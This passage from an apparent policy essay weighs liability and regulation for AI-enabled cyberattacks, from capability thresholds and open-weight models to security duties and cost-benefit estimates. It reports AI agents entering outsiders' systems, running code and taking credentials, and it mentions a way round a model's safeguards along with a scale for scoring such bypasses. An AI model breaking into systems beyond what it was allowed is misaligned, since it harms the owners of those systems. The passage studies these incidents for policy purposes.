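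Criminal law fits these cases poorly because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. The same requirement weakens a civil claim under the act, leaving negligence and trespass. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass because they had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. Agents that ran code and took credentials did more to the computers than those emails did, but an agent that only read files might not have.

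A company such as Hugging Face could therefore probably recover something from the developer, at least through a settlement, if it could show a recoverable loss. It is less clear who would pay when one organisation runs another's model. In AISI's July test, Anthropic had built the model, but AISI had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The taskforce emphasises who supervised the system, or should have, which would put much of the responsibility on AISI.

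Victims of small losses will probably have to bear them. Services Australia can count the staff time it spent investigating the Medicare breach, but its portal suffered little obvious damage, and taxpayers will bear the cost unless OpenAI offers to pay. The volunteers who run a wiki full of agents' posts have lost evenings, but a court is unlikely to award them enough to justify a lawsuit.

### Malware written with an open-weight model

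Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a private server and uses it to write ransomware. The ransomware locks a wholesaler's systems, and the company loses £2 million. The police never identify the criminal.

The wholesaler would first have to prove which model the criminal used, and malware seldom contains good evidence of that. Then it would have to satisfy the "but for" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the loss would not have happened without its conduct. This is the question of uplift applied to one attack. Some courts in cases about toxic substances have used the following calculation when they could not trace an individual illness to its cause:

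probability that the exposure caused the harm = (R₁ − R₀) / R₁

R₁ is the risk with the exposure and R₀ the risk without it. If open-weight models raised a wholesaler's yearly risk of such an attack from 2% to 3%, the probability that they caused this attack would be one in three. A civil claimant normally has to show a probability above one in two, so the models would have to more than double the risk. Even then, the criminal might have used a rival model with the same result.

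English courts sometimes relax the test for causation when harm has several possible causes, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI. The criminal's own decision to attack would still be an obstacle to a claim. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owners of an empty cinema were not liable when vandals started a fire there that spread to neighbouring buildings. Lord Goff allowed for an exception where someone carelessly creates a source of danger that others can be expected to misuse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* identifies this exception as a possible argument against whoever enabled the misuse of an AI system.

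The argument might work against someone who removed a model's safeguards and advertised the result to criminals. It would probably fail against the developer of a general-purpose model, who cannot stop misuse after publishing the files. A developer could therefore reduce its liability for later misuse by giving up control of the model, unless a court treated publication itself as careless. Websites that host models keep some control over them, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* includes hosting suppliers among the parties the taskforce considered. A site that left an openly criminal model online after a police warning would be easier to sue than the company that trained the original.

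The EU's directive would not help, because the wholesaler is a company and its loss is commercial. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may protect some publishers of open-weight models even from claims by individual victims.

The wholesaler therefore pays, unless it has insurance or can show that a supplier's defective software let the attacker in. A much larger company might get public help. After a cyberattack shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for more than a month, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the carmaker and its suppliers going, as Miller recalls, though the company still had to repay it.

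## Arguments for acting on capability evidence and for relying on existing duties

Under existing law, the victim of an AI-enabled attack would bear much of the loss. Some people therefore want governments to act on evidence of what models can do, before an attack happens. Others think governments would achieve more by enforcing the security duties that organisations already have.

### The case for acting on capability evidence

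Bengio and colleagues, who named the evidence dilemma, explain that AI models change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of the effects on society. They recommend no particular policy, but they think the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is thinnest. Cybersecurity only partly fits that description. The evidence on losses is thin, but Bengio and colleagues list software vulnerabilities among the risks with robust evidence.

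People who would act early usually rely on four premises:

1. Data on losses arrive late.
2. Models improve faster than legislators can write laws.
3. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.
4. Before release, only the developer can test a model or let others test it.

They conclude that governments or companies should decide in advance which test results will trigger which duties. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky calls such a rule an if-then commitment. If a model has a specified capability, the developer must have specified protections in place, and must delay release or development until they are. His example is about advice on chemical and biological weapons, but OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability has the same form.

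Such a rule appeals to people who disagree about when the dangerous ability will arrive. Those who expect it soon will also expect the protections soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than tests. The rule still has to specify the right capability and a protection worth its cost. Karnofsky assumes in his example that the benefits exceed the costs.

Testers usually check for a dangerous ability with an easier task, reasoning that a model that fails it can't do the hard one. During 2026, this method became little help for assessing cyberattack ability. Two models completed AISI's hardest range, and the institute had no harder one to test them on. A developer in that position can build a harder test or assume that its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI took the cautious second option with GPT-6 Astra in August, when it could not rule out that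 the model had reached the Critical level.

#### How the premises hold up

Evidence that attackers are using a tool can appear quickly, even though loss data arrive late. CrowdStrike described a campaign that used ARTEX about ten weeks after the tool's publication. The NCSC's annual figures for the period that includes the ARTEX wave will probably not appear until November 2027. By then, open-weight models could already have matched the Astra models.

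Models also improve faster than laws take effect. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed Zero Energy, but a model released in September solved it. The EU adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, but the main requirements take effect in December 2027. However, the same speed would make a capability rule obsolete if legislators wrote a particular test into it. A duty to fix known flaws does not go out of date like this. Rapid improvement therefore supports a law that sets the duty and lets a regulator change the test.

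The claim that nobody can recall an open-weight model is the best supported of the four. ARTEX is a scaffold rather than a model, but it too kept spreading after its developer withdrew the code. Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained* that there is a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. There is also less time to prepare than before. AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

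A British or American rule may not help much. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and Chinese models dominated the ten exposed ARTEX installations that Check Point examined. American models were configured on only three, according to IT-Online. Stricter rules for American developers would have left most of those operators with the models they were already using. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that most assessments suggest China already has models with such cyber abilities or will have them within about a year. It calls for urgent defensive work, which would help wherever the attacker's model came from.

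The premise about testing is true of closed models. AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release only because OpenAI gave it access. But one test before release is not enough, because even a diligent developer cannot test a model with a scaffold that appears later, as ARTEX did.

### The case for relying on existing duties

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change economies gradually because organisations are slow to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that this argument does not cover misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt. To address misuse, they propose resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They consider restrictions on models brittle because such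 restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, which cheaper training could remove.

Security practitioners provide much of the evidence for this position, though not all of them share its conclusion. The NCSC's staff say that attackers exploit familiar weaknesses and that basic security should come first, but the agency also treats new capability results as urgent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers mostly exploit old weaknesses.
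2. Test scores do not measure harm.
3. Security duties protect against any attacker, with or without AI.
4. Capability rules burden defenders and favour large firms.

Governments should therefore enforce existing duties and help organisations to meet them, instead of restricting models.

#### Old weaknesses and new ones

The ARTEX wave supports the first premise. Google agrees with the NCSC that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" and that attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found criminals with few resources carrying out complex attacks that were previously only theoretical. So the number of people able to exploit a weakness can grow even when the weakness is old.

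Some evidence supports the other side. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and the count does not show how many of the exploits involved AI. But if the rise continues, a duty to install patches will protect fewer victims, because a zero-day has no patch. Zero Energy also supports this side. Its builders planted no attack route, although their configuration error and the missing patches left the network with ordinary weaknesses. Duties to limit access, watch for intruders and keep backups would still help against a flaw that nobody knew about.

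#### What scores leave out

A test score does not measure harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI performs in tests and how useful or risky it is in the world. In the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, the attacker made no money from the agents' 230 findings.

Summaries can also omit test conditions. The *International AI Safety Report*'s executive summary says that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. The figure matches the result of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems together found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted.

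But a score can be useful without measuring harm. The Zero Energy result shows that a model can take over a hardened network by itself. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Haigh, after seeing the result, judged that the newest models could, and probably can, breach some British organisations unaided. He added that such attacks would be detectable, which helps only if defenders react in time. His expert judgement is based partly on what he knows about British networks and goes further than the test does. Regulators need judgements like this, with the reasons stated, because a loss figure will not be available soon enough.

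#### Whether the duties are working

The best argument for relying on existing security duties is that they apply whoever the attacker is, and would still apply after an open-weight model had matched Astra, when a rule for developers could do little. ARTEX seems to confirm this, since the NCSC found that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The same finding shows that many organisations had not followed standard good practice, and some of the victims were governments. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, say in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) that capability is advancing faster than the mechanisms needed for security and that incentives are often misaligned with long-term resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience. They blame weak government capacity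 in the United States and the need for many decision-makers to cooperate. They want governments to do much more, including paying for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, so citing them to defend the present level of enforcement would misrepresent their position.

Like Anthropic's researchers, they are encouraged by earlier bug-finding programs, which became standard tools for defenders. But those programs only find flaws, whereas the Astra models planned and completed an intrusion. Defenders could download ARTEX as easily as criminals could, yet the NCSC expects AI-based defence programmes to take time to mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the meantime, the NCSC's advice includes planting decoy credentials, which use up an agent's attempts and raise an alarm. AI may help defenders in the long run, as the earlier programs did, but that would do little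 to protect a hospital in 2027.

#### Who pays for capability rules

Direct evidence shows that capability rules can burden defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from the leading models. A more serious case came in June 2026, when the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing it, when its own researchers had tested the safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a way round the safeguards that amounted to asking a model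 to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could do without a workaround.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June restriction had all three features. A law requiring developers to test models before release would have the first two in a milder form, but it would go through the legislature. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to licensing, bans on open-weight models and emergency powers.

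The evidence that capability rules favour large firms is much weaker, and no published study has measured how cyber capability rules have affected competition. The theory is sound, because some compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. A safety report that costs £5 million to produce would equal 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of £10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of £50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties.

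Large firms may also have an advantage in defence, since a small hospital was unlikely to be among the 50 or so organisations that first received Mythos Preview.

### How much proof to demand

The two camps disagree about the standard of proof as well as the facts. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. For cyberattacks, this standard comes close to requiring evidence of uplift. RAND's randomised trial shows how hard the standard is to meet, since the tools had changed within months of the trial's end. If governments accept it without funding faster trials, they may never have evidence about current models.

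Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote Casado and reply that too high a standard of proof blocks the rules that would produce the proof. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about procedure, such as duties to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty, because the duty would improve the evidence.

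Casper and colleagues were answering a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The dispute is smaller than it looks because a reporting duty is not highly committal, so both sides could support one. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also ask for tests before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues fear that politicians and companies will use the call for evidence as an excuse for delay, despite its careful wording.

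#### Choosing the standard by the cost of the measure

A measure is worth taking when

probability that the danger is real × loss prevented if it is real > cost of the measure

Suppose that publishing an open-weight model would cause £100 million in losses if the model is as dangerous as some experts fear, and none if it isn't. A ban on publication would prevent any losses but cost developers and users £60 million. The ban is worthwhile only if the model is more than 60% likely to be that dangerous. An official who thinks the probability is 20% should reject the ban.

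Now suppose that the government can hold back publication for three months, at a cost of £5 million, while testers find out whether the danger is real. If it is, the government imposes the ban and society gains £40 million overall. If it isn't, publication goes ahead. The hold is worthwhile when

probability × £40 million > £5 million

which is true of any probability above 12.5%. The official who rejected the ban should support the hold. Real tests are less conclusive, and a hold in one country does nothing about models published elsewhere. Still, the example supports Casper and colleagues on the main point, since a measure that gathers evidence can need far less proof than one that restricts a product permanently.

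The absence of harm so far is also weaker evidence than it seems. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A vehicle with a 28% chance of failure on each flight would still complete nine flights about 5% of the time. Similarly, a year without a disastrous AI-enabled attack does little to rule out a high risk, especially as models became much stronger over the course of 2026.

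#### Who gains from delay, and who gains from action

Casper and colleagues compare the call for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which stressed scientific doubt to postpone regulation. They say that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article, including a vice president at Meta, had links to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed these links, but they do not show that its argument was wrong.

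Some people also gain from early action. Gekker and colleagues include employees of Irregular, which sells security testing of AI models, and disclose that the company could profit if their recommendations are adopted. The experts they consulted ranked one of those recommendations, specifications for the most rigorous security testing, second for cost-effectiveness. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias, which reduces but does not remove the concern.

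Both sides also pick historical examples that support their case. Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the warnings proved right. Kapoor and Narayanan focus on the 1990s, when the American government tried to control exports of encryption software and to require a way for officials to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Neither set of examples shows how often warnings about a new technology come true.

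### Proposals that join the two approaches

#### Assessing the whole system

Riegler and colleagues want regulators to assess a model together with its scaffold. They built a system around a very small open-weight model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the handcrafted parts, the model found at most two. They also cite a study in which one model's pass rate on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. Their own experiment used a single target with planted flaws, so it shows that a scaffold can make a large difference, but not how much difference it usually makes.

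One proposal would give the duty to assess a system to whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do, which is often the builder of the scaffold. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, distributors and importers, and none of those roles clearly fits a scaffold builder. The proposal would suit a company that sells a scaffold or runs one for customers. It would not have worked well for ARTEX, whose developer lost control of the code by publishing it. Criminals now control some of the copies, and they will not send assessments to a regulator.

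Riegler and colleagues also describe a scale that Anthropic is developing with its partners to score ways around a model's safeguards from zero to four. A finding scores zero if a public tool could produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help. A shared scale like this would have given officials a better basis for the June restriction, because they would have had to consider what the finding added to attackers' existing abilities. Its weakness is that Anthropic, whose products it scores, wrote the first draft.

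#### Turning test scores into estimates of loss

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares cyber thresholds published by AI companies. Most describe what a model can do, such as finding zero-days. Meta's describes an outcome, such as the complete takeover of a fully patched company network for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Magic, a smaller developer, sets its threshold at a model making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find a zero-day. Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds rested only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and had weak links to evidence.

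They propose using Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that lead to it. When new evidence changes one quantity, the network recalculates the others.

In an invented example, a group of organisations faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year, and each success costs £100,000. One attempt in ten gets in. Once inside, an ordinary attacker takes over the network 20% of the time, and an attacker with an Astra-level model always does. Half of the takeovers finish before the defenders react. One attempt in ten uses an Astra-level model while only closed versions exist, and six in ten would if an open-weight version appeared.

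| Expected yearly loss | No open-weight version | Open-weight version appears | Average if the chance of one is 30% | Average if the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences as they are | £1.4 million | £3.4 million | £2.0 million | £3.0 million |
| Defenders react sooner, so that only a quarter of takeovers finish | £0.7 million | £1.7 million | £1.0 million | £1.5 million |

If there is a 30% chance of an open-weight version being released, faster defence would save £1.0 million and a rule that prevented the release would save £0.6 million. At an 80% chance, the rule would save slightly more than faster defence, £1.6 million against £1.5 million. But a rule that binds only some of the world's developers would save a fraction of that, so faster defence saves more in both cases unless governments can bind the others too. Doing both always saves the most.

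The calculation depends heavily on the guess that use would rise from one attempt in ten to six in ten, and nobody has measured anything like it. A regulator could mistake the output for a measurement. The network is more useful for showing which missing number matters most. Jackson and colleagues offer it as a way to organise evidence and do not propose one definitive threshold.

#### Giving defenders a head start

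Axios reports that in August, days after warning about Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with fewer restrictions. Such early access uses a capability finding to help people meet their existing duties. It also answers the complaint that capability rules burden defenders, at least for those the developer approves.

A head start is useful only if organisations install the fixes in time, and health-care organisations take much longer on average than the four to seven months available. Governments could therefore link the two kinds of rule. When a model passed a stated threshold, operators of essential services would get a shorter deadline for fixing systems exposed to the internet, and money if they could not afford the work. The deadline would be legally binding, unlike Haigh's call for repairs within hours.

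Courts could also connect the approaches. Casper and colleagues recommend 15 measures, including a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. A victim could then show that the developer had omitted a precaution its competitors took, which is the hardest part of many negligence claims. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed gave courts this power in February 2025.

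### Matching responses to findings

A government can err by acting on a danger that proves small or by waiting while a serious one develops. The harm from each mistake depends on the response. If a warning proves exaggerated, faster patching will still have protected organisations against ordinary criminals, but a ban on publishing a model will have deprived researchers and defenders of a useful tool. Waiting does the most harm when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's files, because no later decision can reverse the release.

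| Finding | Response it can justify | Cost of acting if the danger proves small | Cost of waiting if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes a realistic attack in a test | Protection of the model's files, release in stages, early access for defenders, further tests | Refused requests from legitimate users, later products | Attackers get the model before defenders have prepared |
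| A controlled trial shows that a current agent helps novices | Stricter limits on public access, tests before anyone publishes the weights | Students and small security firms lose a useful tool | Many more people can attempt serious attacks |
| Investigators confirm that attackers use AI against familiar weaknesses | Enforcement of security duties, funding for weak organisations, a record of AI use in each incident | Little, since the repairs also stop ordinary attacks | The same weaknesses let in more attackers, more quickly |
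| A developer's own agent enters an outsider's system | Containment rules, prompt notice to the victim, compensation | Slower and more expensive research | More intrusions, some of which victims never discover |
| Experts forecast that open-weight models will match the best closed ones within months | Earlier deadlines for repairs, a short hold on publication for testing, talks with other countries | Money spent sooner than necessary, delayed research | A dangerous model spreads and nobody can withdraw it |
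| Losses rise more among exposed organisations than among similar ones | Wider liability, compulsory insurance, lasting limits on the products responsible | Firms pay for losses that AI did not cause, and some useful products disappear | Victims go on paying for other people's decisions |
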